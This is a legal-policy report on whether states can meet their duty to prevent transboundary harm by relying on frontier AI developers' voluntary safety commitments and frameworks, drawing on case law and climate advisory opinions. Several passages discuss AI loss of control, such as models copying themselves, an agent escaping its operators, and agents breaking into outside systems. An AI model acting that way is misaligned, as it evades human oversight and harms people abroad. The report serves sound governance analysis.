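# Can a state meet its duty to prevent AI harm by relying on companies' voluntary safety commitments?

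## What the duty to prevent harm is and what AI companies have promised

International law requires a state to take care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm to other states. This duty to prevent harm, also called the no-harm rule, developed through disputes over smelter fumes, sea mines and polluted rivers. Advanced AI raises a new question about the duty because the companies that build the most capable systems have so far managed the most serious risks largely under policies they wrote themselves.

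Suppose a state is home to a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The government has passed no law on loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human oversight and its operators cannot readily stop or correct it. When a neighbouring state asks what the government is doing about this danger, it replies that the developer has published a safety framework, under which the company will test its models and hold back any it cannot make safe. Whether the government has done its duty depends on how much care the law demands of a state and on exactly what the company has promised.

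### Where the duty comes from

Accounts of the duty to prevent harm usually start with an arbitration over a smelter in western Canada whose sulphur dioxide damaged trees, soil and crops in Washington State. According to InforMEA, the United Nations' portal on environmental treaties, in 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 for past damage. In 1941 it held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, provided the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. Although a private company owned the smelter, the tribunal gave the Canadian government the duty to ensure that the company's conduct complied with international law.

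The second classic case concerns what a state knows. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, with serious loss of life. Albania had neither announced the minefield to shipping nor warned the approaching ships. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, without needing to find that Albania had laid the mines (*Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, 1949). The passage that later lawyers cite, reprinted in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), describes every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" against the rights of others.

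The International Law Commission, the body of jurists that the United Nations charges with codifying international law, turned these scattered rulings into its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The articles require a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across borders or at least to minimise the risk of it. These risks include a low probability of disaster as well as a high probability of lesser harm. Article 5 requires states to implement the duty by "legislative, administrative or other action", and Article 6 requires them to authorise hazardous activities in advance. Where private firms carry out the activity, the commentary limits the state's task to setting up and applying an appropriate regulatory framework. Defenders of voluntary commitments will rely on the words "other action",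 while critics will cite the authorisation requirement and the phrase "regulatory framework".

The articles cover only activities that threaten harm through their "physical consequences", a limit set long before anyone had to decide whether it covered training an AI model. They are also not a treaty. The General Assembly only "took note" of them, as Pemmaraju (2023), formerly the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. Their force therefore depends on how accurately they state customary international law, the rules that bind states because states follow them in practice and accept them as law.

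### Care, not success

Lawyers judge a state under this duty by the standard of due diligence, which concerns what the state did with the means it had, not whether harm occurred. In legal terms, the duty is an obligation of conduct, which requires a state to make the necessary efforts, rather than an obligation of result, which requires it to achieve an outcome.

A school trip to a lake shows the difference. If the school has told parents that the bus will be back by four, it owes them a result, and a bus that arrives at six has broken the promise however hard the driver tried. Keeping the children safe in the water is an obligation of conduct. The school must check the weather, put adults on the bank and count heads, and if an accident still happens, it has not failed in its duty. If it posted nobody on the bank because the older pupils had promised to stay in the shallows, whether it had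 met its duty would depend on how deep the water was, how well the pupils had kept earlier promises, and how hard it would have been to send a teacher.

*Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), on climate change, repeats an earlier ruling that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent harm as far as possible, but cannot be obliged to succeed whatever the circumstances. The court called this standard "stringent" in the case of the climate.

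The International Law Commission set the general level of care at that "expected of a good Government", one with a legal system and enough resources to control and monitor activities in its territory. Ultrahazardous activities call for stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement, and a rich state with developed institutions must take more care than a poor one. A state also has to keep up with technological change, because a measure that was reasonable in one decade may be inadequate in the next. It must deal with the dangerous activities it knows about and look for others.

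The commentary also gives two examples of governments that fell short. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, the United States claimed against Britain over warships that private British yards had built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued, in effect, that a government need only use the powers its domestic law gives it. The tribunal replied that a neutral state was obliged to amend its laws when they were insufficient. The case concerned neutrality in war, so it applies to peacetime industry only by analogy, but the analogy is close when a government argues that it had no statute to act under. In 1986, chemicals from the Swiss firm Sandoz polluted the Rhine, and the Swiss government acknowledged that it had lacked due diligence because it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

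Much of the recent law on due diligence comes from advisory opinions, in which a court states what the law is at the request of an international body. The International Court of Justice says that its advisory opinions, unlike its judgments, are not binding, though they carry its authority. A Swiss government explainer adds that the opinion does not bind states, but the international law it interprets does. A government can therefore ignore an advisory opinion without breaching a judgment, but it will find it hard to argue afterwards that the law is different.

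### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to a list of eight commitments at the White House, which the law firm Jones Day, in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), described as non-binding. The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies undertook to:

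- have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that anyone who stole them could use to run the model;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- make AI-generated sound and images recognisable;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
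- do research on risks to society;
- apply AI to problems such as cancer detection and climate change.

The red-teaming was to cover help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, and models' ability to copy themselves, the item closest to loss of control. But the promise applied only to "major public releases" of models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not cover models that a company used only internally. None of the eight commitments obliged a company to withhold a model that did badly in the tests.

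The White House presented the list of voluntary commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force. The list contains no penalty for breaking them. An Associated Press report carried by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that some commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

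The second set came from the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixteen were the seven White House companies, IBM, xAI and seven organisations from outside the United States: Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. By April 2025 twenty organisations had accepted the commitments, according to Wilhelm (2025) in *AI Policy Corner*.

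The Seoul commitments went further than the White House list. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how the company would stay below them, and say what it would do if it reached one. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. They also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree, and to share more with their home governments "as appropriate".

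These commitments also carry no penalty, and no outside body judges whether companies keep them. A company may continue if it judges the remaining risk tolerable, and it may change its approach if it publicly explains why. Missing the deadline had no formal consequence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, identified six signatories in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that had not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

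### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, when METR last updated its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Most follow the same sequence, and OpenAI's rules on biological weapons illustrate it.

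The company first sets a capability threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices (people with only basic technical training) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. The higher "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

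The company then tests the model. Anthropic, for example, ran trials to measure how much access to one of its models helped novices, checked how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. A half-hearted test can underestimate a model and place it below the threshold when its real capabilities are above it. In seven of the twelve frameworks, companies say they intend to draw out a model's full capabilities.

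Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards, mainly security measures to prevent theft of the weights and restrictions on the released model to keep users from exploiting the dangerous capability. The company then decides whether to deploy the model or continue developing it. OpenAI's policy is not to deploy a "High" model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and to require safeguards for a "Critical" model while it is still in development. Nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

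The developer sets the thresholds, tests its own model against them and judges whether the safeguards suffice. It can also change the thresholds. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, five of them from 2026. Some revision is sensible in a field that moves this fast, but a government that relies on a framework is relying on a text that the developer can amend.

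Which risks a framework covers matters as much for the state in the opening example. In METR's comparison, only Naver's and xAI's frameworks listed loss of control by name, and Google DeepMind's listed misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Others covered related risks such as autonomous replication or the automation of AI research, while Meta's covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. A government could therefore point to a published framework that did not address the risk its neighbour was asking about.

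### A promise, an enforceable promise and a rule

Company commitments can matter without being law, but it is easy to overestimate how much they matter.

A company that breaks a non-binding promise, such as the Seoul commitment not to deploy a model above the threshold, risks criticism, losing customers and displeasing governments, but no court will order it to keep the promise.

Existing law can sometimes enforce a promise indirectly. In the United States, federal trade law forbids deceptive commercial practices, so a regulator may pursue a company that tells customers it tests its models in a certain way and does not. Securities law can apply when the false statement misleads investors, and a promise written into a contract binds the company to the other party. The law firm DWT presumably had this partly in mind when, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven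 Leading Companies* (2023), it credited the White House list with "some measure of accountability". Under trade and securities law, however, the wrong is the misleading statement, so a company that promised nothing commits no deception by running the risk, and neither does one that openly rewrites its policy before departing from it. Promises qualified by phrases like "as appropriate" are also hard to prove false. And these laws protect customers, investors and contract partners, whereas the duty to prevent harm exists to protect people in other countries.

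A rule binds a company whether or not it has promised anything. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The developer still chooses most of the content, including the thresholds, but departing from the framework it has published breaks the law. This is a form of co-regulation, in which industry writes much of the detail and the state requires, checks and enforces it. The same document can be only a promise in one jurisdiction and a legal duty in another, so a neighbouring state that wants to know how well it is protected has to ask what the host government could do if the developer stopped following it.

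## Whether the duty to prevent harm covers privately built AI

When a neighbouring state raises concerns about loss of control of AI, a government can avoid defending its developer's safety framework by replying that international law imposes no duty to prevent this kind of harm. If that is right, the neighbour has no legal complaint about voluntary commitments, even if it thinks they are a poor safeguard. No international court has ruled on the point, and the lawyers who have written about it disagree.

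### The argument from precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors in Hong Kong, make the fullest case for a duty in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that the law already requires states to regulate AI development because it might cause human extinction. They do not claim that extinction is likely, and they accept that experts disagree about whether the threat exists, but they argue that the law does not let governments wait for experts to agree.

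Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary approach, the principle that scientific uncertainty about a serious risk is no reason to delay preventing it. Its best-known wording, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is about preventing "environmental degradation", so they have to argue that the principle also applies to AI. They point out that states have already applied it beyond the environment, in treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and in world trade rules that let governments adopt provisional health measures while the evidence is incomplete. They add that the principle was about people from the start, since the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns.

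A government could accept all this and still say that precaution permits it to regulate without requiring it to. On that reading, a state that restricts a product on incomplete evidence can cite the principle in answer to a trade complaint, but a state that does nothing breaks no rule. To argue that precaution is required, Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2011 advisory opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which addressed the duties of a state that sponsors a contractor working on the deep seabed. The chamber held that due diligence calls for precaution where the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and that a state which disregards them fails in its duty. The parallel with AI is attractive because in the seabed case, too, a contractor creates the risk and the state is responsible for its own supervision.

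The argument is weakest where it extends the precautionary principle beyond environmental law, and Druzin and colleagues themselves cite authority against this. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Appellate Body said in 1998 that outside environmental law the principle had yet to receive "authoritative formulation", and a WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. The health treaties are only a partial answer. In each of them, states agreed to precaution on a specific subject, which may mean that they were applying a general principle, or that they think they have to agree to precaution each time.

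Druzin and colleagues also suggest that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it. They concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support. In its 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment, on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a shared river, the International Court of Justice did not accept that the precautionary approach reverses the burden of proof.

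John McGinnis, an opponent of regulation whom Druzin and colleagues quote, also argues that AI's benefits are substantial and certain while experts have reached no consensus on existential risk, so regulators should wait until they know more. One reply is that even Cass Sunstein, whose *Laws of Fear* is an influential attack on precaution, accepts it for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. This is a good answer to the charge that precaution against AI is irrational, but it does not show that states have a legal duty to take precautions.

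### The argument from the right to life

Druzin and colleagues base the duty on human rights law as well as precaution. Human rights law has the advantage that courts and committees already exist to hear complaints. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on the subject, forbids the arbitrary taking of life. But it binds only states, so a company whose AI system killed people would not itself have violated it. The United Nations has published principles on how businesses should respect human rights, but they do not create legal obligations.

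The argument that a state must prevent harm from privately built AI relies on what lawyers call a positive obligation, a duty to protect people from threats that the state did not create. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, says that states must take adequate measures of protection against arbitrary loss of life, including continuous supervision. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a natural disaster, so the threat need not be human. In a 2017 opinion on the environment, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states can also be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities that originate in their territory.

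Getting from an uncertain threat to a present duty is harder. In *Osman v. United Kingdom*, a 1998 case about police protection, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of particular people. Nobody can yet show that about loss of control. Druzin and colleagues argue that the law has since moved on:

- In 2019 the Human Rights Committee described the duty as one of due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats", which a state can breach even if nobody dies.
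- In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) the same committee considered a threat to life from sea levels ten to fifteen years ahead.
- The European Court has found that a state must protect life around dangerous activities that have not yet harmed anyone, such as a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes.

If the duty does apply, it demands a lot of states. The European Court has required them to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of a dangerous activity, and to make protective measures compulsory for those who run it. Druzin and colleagues stop there and do not say what form AI regulation should take.

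The argument that a state's duty covers private AI developers is the stronger of the two, because human rights bodies have often applied the duty to harm by private actors. The argument that states must act now despite uncertainty relies on cases about undisputed dangers, such as a reservoir flooding the houses below it, whereas experts disagree about whether an AI system could escape control and kill on a large scale. The Human Rights Committee and the Inter-American Court have explicitly endorsed precaution, but they were writing about the environment.

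Other writers make weaker claims. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, concludes that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed in their territory. AI agents are systems that act on a user's behalf without continuous supervision. *From Compute to Coercion*, a conference abstract on regulating companies that rent out computing power, refers to states' due diligence obligations "where applicable". These qualifications reflect a serious objection to a general duty.

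### The argument that no rule reaches AI

Kenny (2023), a research fellow at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, makes that objection about cyberspace. He does not discuss frontier AI, but a government could apply most of his reasoning to it. He mainly argues that due diligence is a standard attached to particular rules and imposes no duty by itself. A surgeon who operates must do so carefully, but that standard does not require anyone to operate. A state likewise owes due diligence only where another rule, called a primary rule, already requires it to prevent or protect something.

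Kenny supports this with decisions of the International Court of Justice. In *Corfu Channel*, the case about mines in Albanian waters, he traces Albania's duty to British ships' right of innocent passage through those waters. In *Pulp Mills*, the court relied on a treaty about the river and on environmental custom. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, it said that the content of a duty to prevent varies from one treaty to another, and it declined to lay down a general rule. States have also left some dangers without any binding rule. Kenny's example is a government's failure to stop a banking collapse that sets off a global financial crisis.

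His second argument concerns what states have said. In a 2015 report, a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed on norms for the use of information technology. Under norm 13(c), states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out with that technology. A second report in 2021, which the five permanent members of the Security Council joined, explained that a state that learns of such an act should take reasonable steps to detect, investigate and address it. Both reports classed the norm as voluntary and non-binding. Also in 2021, states in a parallel process open to all UN members could not agree to mention due diligence, even in non-binding terms. Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have each said that they see no established legal duty of this kind in cyberspace.

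A customary rule depends on general state practice and a belief that the law requires that practice (*opinio juris*), and Kenny finds neither. He knows of no case in which a state acted against a cyber operation on its territory because it thought the law required it to, and several of the most capable states openly run operations against systems abroad. He also warns that a vague duty would let powerful states decide what counts as "due" and give governments an excuse for mass surveillance.

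Applied to AI, the objection would be that states have made no rule about preventing loss of control, and that the no-harm rule, which developed over many years in environmental law, cannot simply be moved to another field. On this view, the nearest thing to a rule for software is a norm that states have labelled voluntary. Just Security makes it easier to apply that norm to AI, since it treats AI agents acting online as part of the technology that the UN norms cover.

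### The reply from *Corfu Channel*

Other lawyers read *Corfu Channel* as stating a rule for every field. The court's sentence on the knowing use of territory refers to "every State" and is not limited to ships or mines. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to the law of cyber operations that academics wrote under the auspices of a NATO centre, treats that sentence as defining a general principle. Antonio Coco and Talita Dias reached a similar conclusion on different grounds in 2021, arguing that all of international law applies to cyberspace unless states agree an exception, so existing duties to prevent harm also cover online activity. Kenny replies that their argument does away with the consent of states, on which the making of international law depends.

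The reply has more support among governments than Kenny's account might suggest. According to *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023), more than 25 states, including France, Germany and Japan, now call due diligence in cyberspace a binding obligation, and most of them cite *Corfu Channel*. Some advocates overstate the legal support for this obligation. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, a 2026 opinion article, says the 2021 experts' report confirmed the obligation, but that report calls the norm voluntary.

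The court has not settled how far the duty to prevent harm extends. Albania had conceded the general proposition in its pleadings, as *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* points out, so the judges never heard argument on its scope. In the genocide case, the court said that it did not purport to find whether a general obligation to prevent existed. Kenny reasonably takes this as a warning against carrying duties from one field to another, but the court did not rule out a general obligation.

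For AI, however, the no-harm rule may be a better basis than *Corfu Channel*. The *Corfu Channel* duty concerns acts that violate other states' rights and that the host state knows about. The no-harm rule concerns significant harm, even from a lawful activity such as training a frontier model. Of the 25 states that call cyber due diligence binding, only Costa Rica and Norway rely on the no-harm rule, so the group's position gives it little direct support. But the rule is already customary law, which meets Kenny's demand for a primary rule, and it has always protected more than nature. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal referred to injury to "properties or persons", and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles define harm as harm to persons, property or the environment.

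Kenny's practical worries also fit frontier AI poorly. Malicious traffic crosses many countries unseen, and a duty to stop it might require a government to watch everyone's communications. A frontier developer, by contrast, is a known company that trains its models in large, identifiable data centres, so supervising it would be more like inspecting a chemical plant than policing the internet.

The International Law Commission added the wider topic of due diligence to its programme in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, to lead the work, according to its *Due diligence in international law* (2025). Her first report, in 2026, acknowledged a lack of clarity about the concept, according to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*. A lecture she gave for LCIL, Cambridge University's international law centre, addressed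 the dispute over whether there is a general customary duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or only a standard attached to particular obligations.

### What custom means for the United States

The source of any duty matters most for the United States, where many frontier developers are based and which has never joined the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Much of the language that best supports applying the duty to AI, including the "plausible indications" test, comes from a tribunal interpreting that Convention. That language applies to the United States only if it also states customary law, and on precaution the 2011 chamber saw only a "trend" in that direction.

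Customary international law binds even states that have signed no relevant treaty. A state that objects consistently while a rule is forming can exempt itself, but the United States would find it hard to claim this exemption from the no-harm rule because it won damages from Canada in *Trail Smelter*. It also won the *Alabama* arbitration, although Kenny notes that other states never accepted that tribunal's account of due diligence.

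A new customary rule specific to AI seems unlikely to form if the United States opposes it. The International Court of Justice has required state practice to be "both extensive and virtually uniform" and to include the states whose interests are specially affected, and many AI developers are in the United States. The case for a duty therefore has to be that an existing rule covers AI development.

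The United States would probably resist that too. It has said that it "has not identified the State practice and *opinio juris*" for a general due diligence obligation in cyberspace. In May 2026 it was one of eight states that voted against a General Assembly resolution backing the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, which passed with 141 votes in favor, according to 24 Chasa's *Общото събрание на ООН подкрепи становище на Международния съд*, a Bulgarian report drawing on Reuters. Voting against a resolution does not release a state from existing customary law, but it suggests how the US government would answer a claim about AI.

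Human rights law offers a neighbouring state only limited help. The United States has ratified the Covenant but has long maintained that its duties under the treaty do not extend to people outside its territory. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also customary law, which would bind the United States regardless of any treaty, though the dispute about people abroad would remain. Enforcement is also a problem because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, so a neighbour would more likely use the duty in diplomacy than in court.

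### Whether loss of control is significant and foreseeable

Even if the no-harm rule applies to AI, it covers only harm that is significant and that the state could foresee. It is easy to show that catastrophic harm is significant. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, observes that the worst cross-border AI harms would exceed what any single state could regulate or remedy. The Commission's articles do not exclude such a disaster just because it is unlikely.

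Whether the duty covers lesser incidents is more doubtful. If an AI agent escapes its operators and copies a foreign company's files, the company loses money and perhaps secrets, but the articles probably exclude the case because they are limited to "physical consequences". The Commission chose those words to keep out harm from monetary and economic policy, which is much like the banking collapse in Kenny's example. If the same agent shuts down a foreign hospital's electricity and patients die, the harm is physical even though it travelled through a network, and the comparison with a reservoir is much stronger than with a bank.

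Whether AI harm is foreseeable depends on how precisely the state must have seen the danger coming. Nobody can say which model will escape, when, or what it will do. Tran notes that people still dispute how likely catastrophic AI harm is and how it might come about. According to Just Security, states usually answer for foreseeable harms, but AI agents may act unpredictably. During the debate on a Californian AI safety bill, the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, said that fears of machines running amok had "no basis in reality".

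The general danger is much easier to foresee than the particular accident. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In September 2023 Britain's deputy prime minister told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A government that says this in public can hardly claim later that it did not know of the danger, especially since 2026, when developers' own agents broke into outside organisations' systems. Unpredictability may help a state argue that it could not foresee a particular accident, but if a developer cannot tell what its system will do, that is a known risk of the activity and a reason to supervise it.

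The choice of legal test therefore matters more than the evidence. Loss of control over AI would probably fail the *Osman* test, which requires an immediate risk to identified people. It would probably pass the Human Rights Committee's test of a reasonably foreseeable threat, and would quite easily pass the seabed chamber's test of plausible indications. *Osman* concerned police protection of individuals from a known attacker, so the other two tests are closer to the supervision of a hazardous industry. But neither comes from a case about a danger whose existence experts still dispute.

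### A working assumption

The rest of this report assumes, for argument's sake, that the customary duty to prevent harm covers privately built AI where loss of control could kill people or cause serious physical damage in other states, and that this danger is foreseeable enough to call for care now. This assumption requires a court to accept that the no-harm rule depends on the harm, not on the kind of activity that causes it. It does not require precaution to be a general principle of law or due diligence to be a free-standing duty.

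An international court would more likely than not accept that assumption today, because the rule's classic statements already protect people and property and the danger assumed here is grave. It would be less likely to accept it for losses confined to money or data. Until a court rules or the Commission finishes its study, a government could still reject the assumption in good faith and with respectable arguments.

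## The case that only binding rules satisfy the duty

Critics argue that, if the duty to prevent harm covers frontier AI, a government cannot meet it just by accepting developers' promises, because taking proper care over a dangerous private activity requires using the law. They grant that a company's safety framework may be useful, but they think the government must make its own rules, check that companies follow them and be able to stop those that do not. Druzin and colleagues argue that states must regulate AI but leave the form of regulation open, so support for requiring binding rules has to come from the courts. The courts were dealing with pulp mills, greenhouse gases, seabed mining and a rubbish tip, not AI, so the argument depends on how general the judges' reasoning was.

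### Rules, monitoring and enforcement

The *Pulp Mills* case of 2010 concerned two mills that Uruguay had authorised on its border river with Argentina. The International Court of Justice said that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules and measures, show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them (para. 197). Critics say that a government which relies on a developer's framework does none of this, because it has adopted no rule it could enforce and sees only the work that the company chooses to show.

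Defenders of voluntary commitments can cite the same judgment. The court spoke of "rules and measures", and not every measure is a law. It was also interpreting a 1975 treaty on the river that expressly required both countries to make rules. ICJ's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the court's press release, records that Uruguay had failed to co-operate with Argentina during the planning of the mills, but had not broken its substantive environmental obligations by authorising one of them to operate. Cariboni (2010), in *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*, thought the ruling showed how weak the rules against polluting the river were, and quoted the court's finding of "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had lacked due diligence. A state can apparently have weak rules and still meet the standard. But Uruguay had authorised the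 mill, so a public authority had considered the project and could have refused it. A government that relies only on voluntary commitments makes no such decision.

A commission of small island states asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to do about climate change. In *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2024), ITLOS held that greenhouse gas emissions pollute the sea and that states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control this pollution. According to the tribunal, due diligence requires a state to put in place a national system that includes "legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism", and to be vigilant enough to make the system work (paragraph 235). The tribunal considered this obligation particularly relevant where private parties carry out most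 of the activity (paragraph 236).

A government could object that the tribunal was interpreting a treaty that elsewhere requires national laws against several named sources of marine pollution. On that view, the tribunal referred to legislation partly because of the treaty, which the United States has never joined.

The International Court of Justice largely answered this objection in its July 2025 climate opinion. In paragraph 281, the court quoted the tribunal's sentence about a national system while setting out customary international law, which does not depend on the Convention. It introduced the quotation with the words "This means that States must". Paragraph 282 requires the rules and measures to regulate private as well as public operators, with effective monitoring and enforcement. If a court applied that paragraph to AI as written, voluntary commitments alone would fail, because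 no public authority can enforce them.

Defenders can point to a softer version of the same sentence earlier in the opinion. Under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, each state sets its own emissions target and must pursue domestic measures to achieve it. The court treated this too as a stringent obligation of due diligence, but in paragraph 253 it said only that the measures "may include" a national system with legislation, procedures and enforcement. If due diligence required legislation by definition, the court would presumably have written "must" both times. Critics can reply that in paragraph 253 the court was interpreting one sentence of one treaty, whereas paragraph 281 describes the customary duty, which would apply to AI. That is the better reading, although it relies heavily on the single word "must" before a quotation.

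The texts also overlap, because in 2025 the court quoted the tribunal, which in 2024 had quoted *Pulp Mills*, a judgment interpreting a river treaty. Anyone who cites all three as separate authorities is partly citing the same passage three times. The 2025 text still matters most, because in it the court was describing what every state owes.

### A standard that rises with the danger

The standard of due diligence varies, but courts tie it to how dangerous the activity is. This weakens any argument by a government that what it must do about a chemical plant is no guide to what it must do about software. ITLOS said in paragraph 239 that the standard must be stricter for riskier activities, and that risk includes both how likely or foreseeable the harm is and how bad it would be. The International Court of Justice took the same view in paragraph 275 of its opinion.

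Neither court explained how to combine the probability of harm with its severity. If a government multiplied them, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths would call for as much care as the certainty of a thousand deaths. Judges do not calculate this way, but the example shows why a low probability cannot excuse a government from acting when the possible harm is enormous.

ITLOS explained in paragraphs 241 and 243 why the standard for the climate is "stringent". It relied on the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which had concluded with very high confidence that the risks grow with every increment of warming. Scientists broadly agreed that warming of more than 1.5°C would have severe consequences for the sea, some of them irreversible. The tribunal added in paragraph 256 that the standard can be "even more stringent" where pollution affects the environment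 of other states. Critics see the same features in loss of control over AI, which could cause grave and irreversible harm far from the developer's country.

The evidence on AI is different, however. When the International Court of Justice called the standard stringent, it stressed that the character of the risk to the climate was "indisputably established". In paragraph 283 it linked a more demanding standard to generally recognised evidence that significant harm is highly probable. There is no such evidence for loss of control over AI. The court also treated its general standard for the climate as something of a special case, saying that due diligence ordinarily depends on what is reasonable in a state's particular circumstances.

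Critics can answer with the precautionary approach and the seabed chamber's 2011 test of "plausible indications of potential risks". The International Court of Justice agreed with that test in paragraph 294 of its 2025 opinion and placed it within the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. This considerably strengthens the case for applying the test to states outside the Convention, such as the United States, although the court addressed only the environment and added the words "where applicable". ITLOS had also held in paragraph 242 that a state fails in its duty if it does not adequately account for a risk, even when the scientific evidence is insufficient.

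But precaution does not determine what kind of measure a state must take. A government could accept that it must act on plausible signs of loss of control and still argue that asking companies to publish frameworks is a precautionary measure. To show that this is not enough, critics must also rely on the court's requirement that measures regulate private operators. However, the passages that do most to make the standard strict are also the ones that depend most on settled climate science.

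Critics also rely on the wealth and expertise of the states concerned. Paragraphs 290 to 292 of the 2025 opinion require a state to use "all the means at its disposal", so its obligations grow with its capacity, though limited capacity does not justify undue delay. A country with many frontier developers is usually rich and has a working legislature, courts and technical agencies. Critics argue that if passing a statute is among the means at such a state's disposal, the state must pass one.

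Defenders of voluntary commitments answer that governments lack the knowledge to write good rules. Developers understand their models best, so a sensible government uses their expertise instead of writing clumsy rules that may soon be out of date. This is a serious argument about what the law should contain, but it is less convincing as a reason to have no law, because the court also said, in paragraph 283, that a state must actively seek the scientific information it needs to assess possible harm. That will be hard if companies can refuse to answer the government's questions.

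### Who judges whether the care was enough

In paragraph 257 of its climate opinion, ITLOS warned against understanding due diligence as an obligation that "depends largely on the discretion of a State", as governments sometimes treat obligations of conduct. It said that objective factors determine what the obligation requires. The International Court of Justice, in paragraph 300 of its own climate opinion, likewise called for deciding objectively whether a risk of significant harm exists and how due diligence applies to it. Critics argue that if a government cannot be the final judge of whether its own care is sufficient, it cannot leave that judgment to the company that creates the risk, as it does when it relies on the company's frontier safety framework.

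The climate opinions also deal with commitments that states set for themselves. Some governments told ITLOS that complying with the Paris Agreement was enough to meet a state's obligations under the Law of the Sea. The tribunal disagreed in paragraph 223, though it regarded the agreement's temperature goal as relevant to what states must do. *Request for an Advisory Opinion*, a case note that shares the opinion's title, calls this significant because it confirms that states have climate duties from sources other than climate treaties. The International Court of Justice later held that states are not entirely free to choose even their Paris targets. Together the targets must be capable of achieving the agreement's aims, and a state may not present its effort as "an entirely voluntary contribution" that nobody can scrutinise. Critics conclude that if a state's self-chosen targets cannot discharge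 its duty, a company's self-chosen thresholds cannot do so either.

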